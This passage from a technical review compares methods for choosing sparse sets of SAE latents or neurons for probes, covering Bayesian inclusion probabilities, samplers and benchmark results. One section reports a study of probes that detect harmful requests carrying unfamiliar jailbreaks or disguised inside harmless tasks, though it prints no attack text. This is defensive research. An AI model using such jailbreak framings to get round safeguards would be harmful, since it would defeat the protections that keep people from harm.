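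Polson and Sun also applied four of the methods to a standard diabetes dataset with 64 candidate predictors, including interactions. The sampler selected six predictors, SBR eight, the lasso 14 and the elastic net 15, and each larger set contained all the smaller ones. The true subset is unknown, so the result shows only that SBR was nearly as sparse as the sampler.

Fitting a sparse probe is a much harder problem than Polson and Sun's simulations. The simulations had more observations than predictors, so even ordinary least squares had a unique solution, which is impossible with 1,000 texts and 16,384 latents. The simulated predictors were normally distributed, whereas latents are mostly zero. The signal was also so strong that an on-or-off latent would have to agree with a balanced label on 99.75% of texts to match it.

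The sampler's prior inclusion probability θ was 0.5, which would mean expecting 8,192 relevant latents in a dictionary of 16,384. At this value the log odds are zero, so the l0 penalty derived from the prior disappears and the joint mode keeps every predictor. SBR's answers were sparse because cross-validation chose a different penalty, and the sampler's were sparse because it averages over the weights. Their agreement on this easy problem is therefore an empirical finding and does not confirm that SBR finds the mode of the sampler's posterior.

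### Nearly interchangeable columns

Soussen and colleagues tested SBR on columns that are much harder to tell apart. In one task, the data are 300 noisy measurements of a quantity that jumps at a few points, and the method has to find the jumps. Column j is zero before position j and one from there on, so two neighbouring columns near the middle have a correlation of about 0.99. The results for SBR, averaged over 30 datasets per setting, were:

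| True jumps | Signal ÷ noise variance | Errors, best penalty | Errors, practical rule | Columns selected by the rule | Of these, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 316 | 11.8 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 4.2 |

An error is a true column missed or a false one included. The best penalty is the one out of 11 that came closest to the true support, so a user who doesn't know that support could not identify it. The practical rule is a version of the minimum description length criterion, which can be computed from the data alone. In the noisiest setting, SBR with this rule selected about the right number of columns, but more than half of them were wrong. It made 10.9 errors, slightly more than the ten that would result from selecting nothing. A better search would not have helped much, since the seven methods in the comparison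 each made between 7.2 and 10.3 errors even at their best penalties.

Noisy deconvolution, where the columns are shifted copies of a smooth bump, was harder still. Soussen and colleagues tried four settings with 30, 10, 10 and 30 true columns. The lowest error of any method exceeded 20, 10, 10 and 32 respectively, so in three of the four settings an empty support would have scored better than every method. Yet their continuation version of SBR found supports of reasonable size, with 33, 9, 15 and 38 columns, so a plausible number of selected latents is not evidence that they are the right ones.

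This scoring counts a jump found one position too late as two errors, a missed column and a false one. Soussen and colleagues suggest that a fairer measure would account for the distance to the true position. The equivalent for a sparse probe is to give credit for selecting a near-copy of the true latent.

They also found that cross-validation and the Akaike criterion severely overestimated the number of true columns, so Polson and Sun's good results with cross-validation may not hold for a dictionary with many near-duplicates.

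### Weak signals

In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017) varied the ratio of signal variance to noise variance from 0.05 to 6. They consider even a ratio of 1 rare in noisy observational data, because a model could then explain half the variance. They think 20% is more typical, which means a ratio of 0.25.

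Probes can fall anywhere on this scale. An on-off latent that agrees with a balanced label on 75% of texts gives a ratio of 0.33, while agreement on 90% gives 1.8 and on 99% gives 24. A probe for French may well have a strong signal, but one for a vaguer property such as sarcasm may not.

The lasso predicted better than best subset selection when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and worse when it was high. When neighbouring predictors had a correlation of 0.35, the two methods predicted equally well at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations and 10 predictors, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations and 100 predictors. With 1,000 predictors and only 50 or 100 observations, the setting closest to a probe, best subset selection often did not predict better than the lasso even at a ratio of 6. Stronger correlation usually raised the ratio at which best subset selection began to predict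 better.

The lasso's advantage comes from shrinkage. Best subset selection picks the best-fitting subset from a huge number of candidates, so part of that subset's apparent fit is due to chance, but the method still uses the full least-squares weights. The lasso shrinks the weights towards zero, which reduces the resulting error when the signal is weak but introduces bias when the signal is strong. The relaxed lasso, which mixes the lasso's weights with a least-squares fit on the same predictors, performed best overall in the study.

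Hastie and colleagues gave their exact solver three minutes per subset size. With 1,000 predictors, it proved optimality for fewer than two of the 50 sizes on average, so the true best subsets might have predicted better than the ones it found. But forward selection performed about as well as the solver throughout. An earlier study had found forward selection much worse, apparently because that study used the Akaike criterion to choose the number of steps.

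These results concern prediction, and Hastie and colleagues caution that a measure of support recovery might favour a different method. The lasso usually predicted best with many more predictors than the true support contains. Someone who only wants an accurate classifier has good reason to try the relaxed lasso first, but the case for it is weaker if the goal is to identify latents.

The lasso solution is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior, but this prior does not provide PIPs. It has a sharp peak at zero but no point mass there, so every weight is nonzero with probability one. Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021), in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*, simulated 400 observations of ten predictors, three of them relevant. The posterior distributions of the seven irrelevant weights were concentrated at zero under the spike-and-slab prior,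 but under the Laplace prior they were wide and many peaked away from zero.

### Sampling the supports

An exact PIP is a sum over all 2ᵖ supports, which is feasible only for small p. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (Mai, Quiroz and Tran, 2026) enumerates all 8,192 supports for 13 body measurements. For larger problems, the usual method is Gibbs sampling. For each latent j in turn, the sampler compares the probabilities of the current support with and without j, then switches j on or off at random in proportion to them. After many sweeps through the dictionary, the share of sweeps with j switched on estimates its PIP.

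Each comparison requires the probability of the labels given a support, averaged over the weights. Mai and colleagues set the slab's variance equal to the noise variance and average over the unknown noise variance too. With centred labels and standardised columns, the result is

p(y | S) ∝ |M|^(−1/2) · R^(−(n−1)/2)

where M = X_SᵀX_S + I and R = yᵀy − yᵀX_S M⁻¹X_Sᵀy. R is close to the squared error of the fit, and the determinant penalises the extra flexibility of a larger support.

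Near-duplicates make this sampler slow. Suppose A and B are exact copies, the evidence that one of them matters is overwhelming, and five of the 16,384 latents are relevant on average under the prior. A sampler that currently includes A almost never drops it, because the fit would become much worse. To switch to B, it must first add B while A is still included. If a second copy doesn't change the fit, this happens about once in 3,300 sweeps, and A then drops out at its next update. Even 100,000 sweeps would contain only about 30 switches, so the estimated PIPs would have a standard error of about 0.09. A run of 1,000 sweeps would probably contain no switch, and the estimated PIP would be near 1 for one copy and near 0 for the other.

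Zhou and Tan (2025), in *Discrete Hamiltonian-Assisted Metropolis Sampling*, ran a similar experiment with 100 observations of 1,200 genetic variants. The simulated response depended only on the first variant, and they overwrote variant 601 with a copy of it, so each of the two should have a PIP of about 0.5. They tested four samplers that use gradients to propose changes to many predictors at once. After discarding 8,000 draws, they kept 65,000 from each chain. For estimating these two PIPs, the 65,000 draws gave about as much information as 9 or 10 independent draws. A single chain's estimate would therefore have a standard error of about 0.16.

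A sampler can cross between copies in one step if it also proposes swaps, but it has to propose the right pairs, for example by choosing among highly correlated latents. Parallel tempering is more general. Kashiwamura, Kato and colleagues (2026) use it in *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* because samplers that make only local changes tend to get trapped. It runs several chains, each with the likelihood raised to a different power between 0 and 1, and occasionally exchanges supports between them. If the Bayes factor for A or B is 10¹⁰, a power of 0.3 reduces it to 1,000. A chain at that power drops A easily and may pick up B, and later exchanges can pass B to the chain with the full likelihood.

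Slow mixing also makes simulations harder to interpret. In *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026), Gibbs sampling recovered the true model less often as two predictors became more correlated. Some of that decline is unavoidable because the more correlated the predictors are, the less information 100 observations contain about which one matters. But each run had only 1,000 iterations, so the sampler may also have stayed too long with whichever predictor it included first. Longer runs from several starting supports would help separate the two causes.

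Mai and colleagues ran 100,000 Gibbs iterations with 1,000 predictors on a laptop, so Polson and Sun's claim that spike-and-slab sampling is computationally intractable with thousands of observations and predictors now seems too pessimistic. But Mai and colleagues treated their result as only an approximation to the true posterior, and they had no suitable reference for 5,000 predictors.

### Variational approximations

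Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The usual version gives each latent its own probability ρⱼ of being on, independently of the others, and adjusts these probabilities until the resulting distribution q is close to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, which heavily penalises q for giving weight to supports with almost no posterior probability.

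When two latents A and B are identical copies, fitting an independent approximation q to the posterior leads to false confidence in one of them. The posterior puts about half its probability on A alone and half on B alone. If q gives each copy a probability of 0.5, it has the correct PIPs, but it also puts a quarter of its weight on neither copy and a quarter on both. With a Bayes factor of 10¹⁰ and five expected latents out of 16,384, the divergence is 5.1. Setting one probability to 1 and the other to 0 lowers it to 0.7. The optimiser therefore settles on one copy, and its starting point may determine which.

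According to Mai and colleagues, Carbonetto and Stephens reported in 2012 that factorised variational methods give inaccurate posterior inclusion probabilities when predictors are correlated. *Approximating posteriors with high-dimensional nuisance parameters via integrated rotated Gaussian approximation* (2019) compares three fast approximations on correlated predictors. Variational Bayes consistently had the largest errors and the shortest run time.

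Mai and colleagues keep the independent probabilities but change the objective. Their method draws N supports from q and gives each the weight w = p(y, S)/q(S). It then maximises the expected value of

1/(1 − α) · log[(w₁^(1−α) + … + w_N^(1−α))/N]

where α lies between 0 and 1. With N = 1 this is the standard objective. With several draws, one good support is enough to keep the average high, so q no longer has to avoid every bad support. In the example of two copies, with α = 0, the choice of 1 and 0 scores −0.69 for any N, relative to a perfect score of zero. The even split scores −5.1 with one draw but −0.56 with four, so four draws are already enough to make it the better choice.

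They prove that the largest error in any PIP is at most C√(α + 1/(Nα)), where C doesn't depend on N or α. If α shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the bound falls as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many draws. The theorem doesn't require the latents to be independent under the posterior, but it assumes that every support has positive posterior probability, that the search keeps each ρⱼ away from 0 and 1, and that the optimiser finds the global maximum. It sets no limit on C, which could be very large for a big dictionary.

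Many groups of duplicate latents would be a problem in practice. If ten latents in the true support each have an exact copy and all 20 probabilities are 0.5, only one draw in 1,024 contains exactly one latent from each pair, but Mai and colleagues use a total of 300 draws per optimisation step.

Their simulations had 30, 1,000 or 5,000 predictors, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. For the two smaller sizes, they compared the PIPs with those from Gibbs sampling, and all four versions of the new objective were more accurate than the standard one. With 1,000 predictors, the standard objective put many PIPs close to 0 or 1 where Gibbs sampling gave intermediate values. The new versions did so much less often, and they took 10 to 16 seconds, compared with 35 for the standard objective.

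With 5,000 predictors and 500 observations, Mai and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the 20 true predictors, and how good its 95% intervals were for the noise-free response of new observations. The new versions raised the F1 score, which combines the share of selected predictors that are true with the share of true predictors that are selected, by about 0.10. The intervals also improved on average, but less clearly. The new versions took 41 to 87 seconds, compared with 175 for the standard objective. This is encouraging for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but a correlation of 0.8 is far from an exact copy. The prior's expected number of predictors approximately matched the truth, which a researcher with real labels can't arrange.

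### Probabilities from the supports that SBR visits

SBR evaluates p supports at every step, and we could turn these results into approximate PIPs at little extra cost. Under the g-prior with known noise variance, the posterior probability of a support is proportional to

exp(−g/(1 + g) · [E(S) + λ|S|]/σₑ²)

where λ is the penalty whose minimiser is the most probable support. Dividing by the total over the visited supports gives each one a probability. Adding up the probabilities of those that contain latent j gives an estimate of its PIP.

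The relative probability of any two visited supports is exact, so the list can be used to find near-ties. But the total leaves out every support that SBR never evaluated, so the visited ones look more probable than they are. The amount of missing probability can't be determined from the list.

The example with five true latents and three near-copies of each has 1,024 equally good supports, so each of the 20 latents should have a PIP of 0.25. When SBR adds the fifth latent, it also evaluates the three supports that contain one of that latent's copies instead, so the fifth latent and its copies correctly get PIPs of 0.25 each. SBR never tries the copies of the first four latents in an otherwise complete support, so the first four get PIPs near 1 and their copies get PIPs near 0.

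Adding every one-for-one swap of the final support to the list helps only partly, giving PIPs of 0.81 for the five selected latents and 0.06 for their copies. Importance sampling avoids this bias by dividing each support's weight by the probability of drawing it, but a greedy search doesn't draw supports at random, so it has no such probability. SBR's result may be more useful as the starting point for a sampler that includes swaps.

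### A calibration test

Agreement with a long Gibbs run shows that a method approximates the posterior, but not that its PIPs match the truth. The following test compares them with the truth directly:

1. Take X from real activations, so that it has realistic zeros and near-duplicates.
2. Draw a support and weights from the prior, and add noise to produce labels.
3. Run the method on these labels and record every PIP.
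4. Repeat this for several hundred datasets, sort the PIPs into bins, and compare the average in each bin with the share of its latents that belonged to the true support.

Exact PIPs are by definition calibrated over datasets drawn from the prior, for any X, even one with exact copies of a feature. A clear calibration failure therefore points to the code or the approximation. For example, a variational method that settles on one of two copies would put that copy in the top PIP bin, but the choice would be wrong half the time.

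The middle bins need enough entries to be informative. With 16,384 latents and five expected to matter, 200 datasets produce 3.3 million PIPs but only about 1,000 true latents, and nearly all the PIPs are close to zero. Estimating the share of true latents in a bin around 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 independent entries. PIPs from the same dataset are not independent, so resampling whole datasets gives a better estimate of the uncertainty.

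The simulation must draw the true subsets from the same prior that the method uses. If the method dilutes the prior probability of copies, as Barbieri and colleagues describe, the simulation must too.

Passing the test guarantees calibration only on average over the prior. Suppose half of all labelling tasks depend on one latent and half on nine, while the method assumes five for every task. For the earlier example of an orthogonal latent with z = 5, the method reports a PIP of 0.72. Across all tasks, 72% of such latents are in the true subset, but the share is 34% in tasks with one relevant latent and 82% in tasks with nine. A researcher studying a single property has one task and usually doesn't know which kind it is.

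It therefore makes sense to repeat the test with fixed true subsets, such as one strong latent, nine weak ones, or a latent with several near-copies. The method can't be perfectly calibrated in all of these cases at once, since each departs from the prior differently, but the results still show which kinds of property would make it overconfident.

### When the model is wrong

The test as described can't detect a wrong model because it generates the labels from the model that the method assumes. Measuring how errors in the model affect the PIPs requires generating the labels differently while keeping the method the same.

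Treating tokens as independent observations can give irrelevant latents high posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs). Suppose a researcher takes 20 tokens from each of 1,000 texts, gives each token its text's label, and analyses them as 20,000 independent rows. If an irrelevant latent's activations have a correlation of 0.3 between tokens from the same text, the variance of its z-score is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 instead of 1. With a prior mean of five included latents and a slab variance equal to the noise variance, about 350 irrelevant latents out of 16,384 would have a PIP above 0.99 when considered one at a time. Even if all five true latents also had PIPs above 0.99, fewer than 2% of the latents above that threshold would be true.

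Using one row per text removes the dependence between rows from the same text. Kantamneni and colleagues do this by taking only the last token. Rows may still be dependent if several texts come from the same document or template. A simulation can include this dependence by adding a noise term that related texts share.

The assumption of normal noise can fail badly for rare latents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are positive and a latent is on in just three texts, all of them positive. Its z is 5.2, and the linear model gives it a PIP of 0.88. But an irrelevant latent that is on in three texts has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on only in positive ones, so if the dictionary has 4,000 such latents, about four will show this pattern by chance. The test should generate yes-or-no labels, because simulations with normally distributed labels would not reveal this problem.

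A wrong noise variance affects every latent. If the assumed variance is half the true one, the l0 threshold for |z| effectively drops from 4.0 to 2.8, and about 73 of 16,384 irrelevant latents pass it by chance instead of one.

A wrong θ distorts PIPs most in the middle of their range. If θ is five times too high, so are the odds for an orthogonal latent. Only 17% of latents with a stated PIP of 0.5 are then in the true subset, compared with 64% of those at 0.9 and 95% of those at 0.99. Estimating θ from one task is imprecise when only about five latents matter. Pooling many tasks gives a better estimate of the average θ, but that average may not suit a given task.

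The label may also not depend on any small set of latents in the dictionary. In a related case, Kashiwamura and colleagues described coupled metronomes with a simplified model that does not contain the true equations. Their method still identified terms useful for describing the motion and gave each an inclusion probability. This probability can't be the chance that a term belongs to the true equation, since no combination of the candidate terms gives that equation. For a probe, one could instead define the target as the support of a given size that predicts best in a very large sample of texts. Calibration would then be well defined, but only for that size and that collection of texts.

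## Selection methods compared on real language model activations

The true support is unknown for real activations, so most experiments score a selected subset by how well it predicts the label. Selection methods that work very differently get almost the same score.

### Choosing neurons in the Pythia models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing one to eight neurons from a layer of a Pythia model. They fitted a new logistic regression on the neurons each method chose, so differences in score come only from the choice of neurons.

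Three of the methods score each neuron separately. Mean difference subtracts a neuron's average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones. The F-statistic compares the variation between the two classes with the variation within them. Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and it can detect nonlinear relationships. Two other methods consider the neurons together. L1 regression fits a logistic regression with a lasso-type penalty and ranks neurons by the size of their weights, while optimal sparse probing looks for the best k neurons with a cutting-plane solver. Random choice provides a baseline.

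The table shows F1 scores on held-out data, which here measure how well the probe finds positive examples. The scores are averages over models and more than 100 properties, using the best layer for each.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
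| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 |

At k = 5, optimal sparse probing took about 180 times as long as mean difference and scored 0.011 higher. That gain is small, but five neurons chosen by optimal sparse probing did as well as eight chosen by mean difference. A likely reason is that mean difference scores neurons separately, so it can select several with the same information.

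Any proof that the solver's subset was optimal applied only to a restricted problem. All the methods started from the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in the layer, but the solver considered only the top 50 of those. Its probe also included a ridge term, which often had to be fairly strong for the solver to converge quickly. The solver had a one-minute limit, which it often reached at larger k. L1 regression could choose from all 1,024 neurons and scored higher from k = 6 onwards, which is consistent with these limits.

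The shortlist probably helped the random baseline too. In the largest model, the 1,024 shortlisted neurons are about 6% of a layer. If the random neurons also came from the shortlist, they were already among the most informative.

Under squared error, SBR would first choose the neuron with the highest absolute correlation with the label, which also has the highest F-statistic. After that, it ranks neurons by what they add to those already selected. Its accuracy at k = 5 would therefore probably also fall between 0.88 and 0.89, especially since Hastie and colleagues found forward selection about as good as an exact solver.

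Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most and optimal sparse probing when someone needs a guarantee. For comparing many values of k, they recommend adaptive thresholding, which starts with a large set of neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits and repeats. They also suggest using a fast method to find relevant neurons, then an exact one to refine the choice, though the fast method can discard neurons that are useful only together.

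Some properties take many neurons to detect. Sparse probes did poorly at telling true completions of factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. A prior with a mean of five relevant neurons would be wrong for this property, and a better search method would not fix that.

For compound words such as "social security", the loss on held-out text fell steadily as they added neurons, then stopped falling at a clear break. They suggest the break may indicate how many neurons the model uses. If so, loss curves from earlier tasks could help set θ for a new task.

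### Equal accuracy from different subsets

Two methods with an F1 score of 0.89 may have selected entirely different sets of five neurons. A shortlist of 50 neurons contains about 2.1 million subsets of size five, and many of them could predict well. When Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons one at a time on compound words, usually one to five neurons in a layer stood out, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. If one neuron is removed from a probe, another can therefore often replace it.

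A larger test set is an inefficient way to separate such subsets. If two probes disagree on 5% of texts and their true accuracies differ by 0.001, it takes about 200,000 test texts to make that difference twice its standard error. Even a test that large would only indicate which probe predicts better.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, compared subsets of latents by their effects on a model as well as by their probe accuracy. The candidates were the 5,120 latents of an SAE trained on SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model. For each of 20 objects, Baker selected latents by a simple activation-based ranking, by adaptive thresholding and by optimal sparse probing. Each method aimed for the smallest subset whose linear probe reached 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all the latents. Baker then used the subsets to remove the object from generated images.

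The removal score averages the share of images from which the object disappeared and the accuracy with which a classifier still recognised other objects. With removal strengths set automatically, the three methods averaged 0.833, 0.830 and 0.830 over all objects, but individual objects differed widely:

| Object | Simple ranking | Adaptive thresholding | Optimal sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
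| Dogs | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.624 |
| Buildings | 0.689 | 0.609 | 0.918 |
| Humans | 0.510 | 0.645 | 0.741 |
| Trees | 0.965 | 0.719 | 0.719 |

Inserting dogs into other images produced an even larger gap. With the latents from the simple ranking, the classifier's score for dogs changed 5.4 times as much as its scores for other objects, while the ratio was 1.0 with those from optimal sparse probing. Adaptive thresholding matched the simple ranking exactly on dogs, which suggests the two methods selected the same latents.

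The individual results are noisy because Baker used one random seed and only 50 images of each object for removal. Baker also set the edit strength separately for each subset, which may explain part of the gap. Still, subsets chosen to meet the same accuracy target had very different effects on the images, which the averages do not show.

The solver added little to the total computation, most of which went into producing the images and activations. Selecting latents took about 27.9 trillion operations per object with optimal sparse probing and 27.8 trillion with the simple ranking. The same may be true of a language model with long texts.

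### SAE latents against dense probes

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a probe on a few SAE latents can beat a dense probe, which uses the model's whole activation vector. An SAE loses some information, so they expected dense probes to do better when good labels are plentiful. But if latents correspond to separate concepts, a probe on a few of them might learn more from scarce or unreliable labels.

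In their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, they kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest absolute mean difference between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression with an l1 penalty. This screen favours latents with large activations because the difference is in the latents' original units. Suppose half the texts are French. A latent with an activation of 50 on a tenth of the French texts and zero elsewhere has a mean difference of 5. Another latent, with an activation of 2 on every French text and zero elsewhere, has a mean difference of 2, although it separates the classes perfectly. Dividing each latent's activations by their standard deviation changes the scores to 0.46 and 2, which puts the better latent first.

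The dense baselines were logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The main score was the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive text above a random negative one.

For each of the 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the dense baselines and again with SAE probes added to the options. The difference in test AUC is what someone would gain by having SAE probes available. Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would have overstated their performance.

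With up to 1,024 training texts and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. But adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen when a probe scores best on validation data partly by luck.

They then made the tasks harder in three ways:

- They reduced the training set in 20 steps, down to two texts.
- They varied the share of positive texts from 5% to 95%.
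- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random. This also corrupts the validation labels, so they compared one SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The procedure chose them fairly often, since they had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but they did not do better on the test data.

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Its probes used each latent's highest activation in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to the earlier approach, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the dense probes combine tokens too, using learned weights, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

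The experiment tests the dictionary and the selection method together, so a better selection method might have improved the SAE probes. It seems unlikely to have reversed the result, because even probes with 128 latents, which have room for many redundant choices, failed to beat the baselines. Probes generally did better with more latents and with SAEs that activate more latents per token, while the dictionary's width mattered little. Someone who wants an accurate classifier therefore has little reason to limit the probe to a few latents.

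### A test on unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a related test on detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They expected sparse probes to generalise better than dense ones, because a probe with few latents has less capacity to fit incidental patterns in the training data.

The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts also contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model comply. Other prompts placed a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the request's words. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training data.

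A dense linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit the training set. Probes with more latents classified familiar kinds of prompts nearly perfectly but did worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

Smith and colleagues selected latents either by mean difference or by l1 regression and got similar results. For l1 regression, they adjusted the penalty until it kept about the right number of latents, then refitted the probe without a penalty. The choice between these two common methods therefore mattered less than whether the probe used latents or raw activations.

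Some of the gap seems to arise before selection. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost 0.002 in AUC on familiar prompts but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for generalisation. The reconstruction probe's AUC isn't a strict upper limit for probes on the latents, because there are more latents than activation entries and a probe on all of them is more flexible.

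Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise appears only in the training set, a spurious correlation holds throughout the original distribution but fails elsewhere, and a true signal holds both within that distribution and outside it. Sparse and dense probes both did well on held-out prompts from the original distribution, so noise can't explain the difference. The sparse probes must have relied more on spurious correlations.

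A PIP would not show this. If a latent is informative about the label in the original distribution, more training prompts from that distribution will raise its PIP towards 1, even if the latent is uninformative under a new jailbreak. The PIP can be perfectly calibrated for the regression and still mislead someone who wants to know which latents represent harmful intent.

### Objections to these comparisons

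Both teams probed layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the dense baselines did best there. This could put latents at a disadvantage, because a property may depend on a few latents in one layer and many in another, while a dense probe can make up for an unsuitable layer by combining many weak signals. Defenders of the result agree that this is possible but expect the effect to be small. Gurnee and colleagues found that features tend to appear only in specific layers, so they used the best layer for each property. It would be worth repeating the SAE comparison that way.

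A deeper objection is that labelled tasks favour dense probes by design. The labels define the concept, and the dense probe is trained to match it, while the SAE learned its latents without those labels. One commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues imagined a model that uses a concept very close, but not identical, to harmful intent. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would still score lower than a dense probe trained on the benchmark's definition.

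Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even an optimal sparse autoencoder should beat linear probes on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Both teams' results are therefore good evidence about how to build a classifier, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match the model's own concepts.

Others think a fairer test would let someone inspect the selected latents and remove the irrelevant ones, which is hard to do with a dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with AI models instead of people. They selected eight latents for each of three tasks on which SAE probes generalised poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the latents, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. On unfamiliar data, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They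 report a change of 0.077 on the third task, which is presumably a loss because they concluded that this task needs all eight latents.

These gains were much smaller than the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with the unfamiliar examples translated into French. A reviewer would have had good reason to keep the most relevant latent, which had an AUC of 0.99 in English. Its AUC was only 0.64 in French because it did not activate on the French phrase.

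Automatic descriptions can also mislead reviewers. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 and activated on Italian concepts, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who relied on the description would have removed the best latent for the task.

Inspecting latents helped both teams find faults in their data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison, and the corrections also helped the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation separated human from AI-written texts with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

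Researchers can find the same faults without an SAE. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran a dense probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE latents made the problem easier to notice, partly because they already had descriptions.

### How much of a difference is noise

Many of the differences between selection methods are around 0.01, so it matters how much a probing score varies by chance. Chanin (2026) measured this for SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed.

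SAEBench has two versions of sparse probing. The original uses five datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues and chooses the strength of the l1 penalty by cross-validation. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is statistically reliable at the 95% level, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation across seeds.

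| Test | Latents per probe | Mean accuracy | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 1 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Original sparse probing | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Original sparse probing | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |

The threshold of 0.008 applies to an average over 113 tasks. If the noise is independent between tasks, the threshold for a single task is about √113 times larger, or roughly 0.08. For a single property, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two selection methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the test set is large or the comparison covers several seeds.

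Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, with three random seeds each, and evaluated them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants by more than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, and two others were sae-probes with one and with five latents. With 16 latents per probe, a different variant scored best on sae-probes for each of the three seeds. The original test's rankings with one latent and with ten were negatively correlated (−0.4).

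A repeatable score may not measure SAE quality, so Chanin also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and checked whether SAEs with higher scores recovered those features better. Some of the test labels depended on a combination of features, as in the earlier example of capital and lowercase L. Another SAEBench test removes latents linked to a spurious attribute, and its scores became negatively correlated with dictionary quality when many latents were removed. Chanin concluded that sae-probes was the most reliable of the tests, although similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with sae-probes.

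That conclusion supports using sparse probes to rank dictionaries, but it doesn't validate the latents selected for any particular task.

### How researchers choose latents in 2026

Recent work still relies mostly on simple rankings and l1 regression. For example, in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) looked for latents related to properties such as the civility of comments at city council meetings. They planned to steer a language model by raising the activations of these latents while it writes, and then measure how the resulting texts affect readers.

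They first removed noisy latents and standardised the rest, which avoids the bias towards large activations. They kept the 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 latents with the largest mean difference and fitted an l1-penalised logistic regression to each set. Because the weights depend on how many latents the regression includes, they ranked each latent by its median position across the fits. Finally, they chose latents by hand from the top of the ranking, using published descriptions.

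Ranking by median position favours latents that stay important as the shortlist grows. But all the shortlists come from the same labelled texts and each contains the previous one, so a latent that looks good by chance in those texts can rank high in every fit. Like ranking by PIP, the method can also push near-duplicates down the ranking, because the l1 penalty is the same regardless of how two identical latents share the weight. A high median position is therefore evidence of stability, but it isn't a probability that the latent belongs to the support.

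Besides ranking the latents, Feldman and colleagues steer the model with each chosen latent and score how steadily the concept increases in the text and how coherent the text remains. This tests whether a latent is useful for their purpose, which is more informative than measuring probe accuracy more precisely. The test does not show whether a latent they passed over would have worked as well.

Other researchers rank latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when they ablate each one. This method doesn't need labels, but its results can be hard to reproduce. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important latents for GPT-2 had no match in a separately trained SAE.

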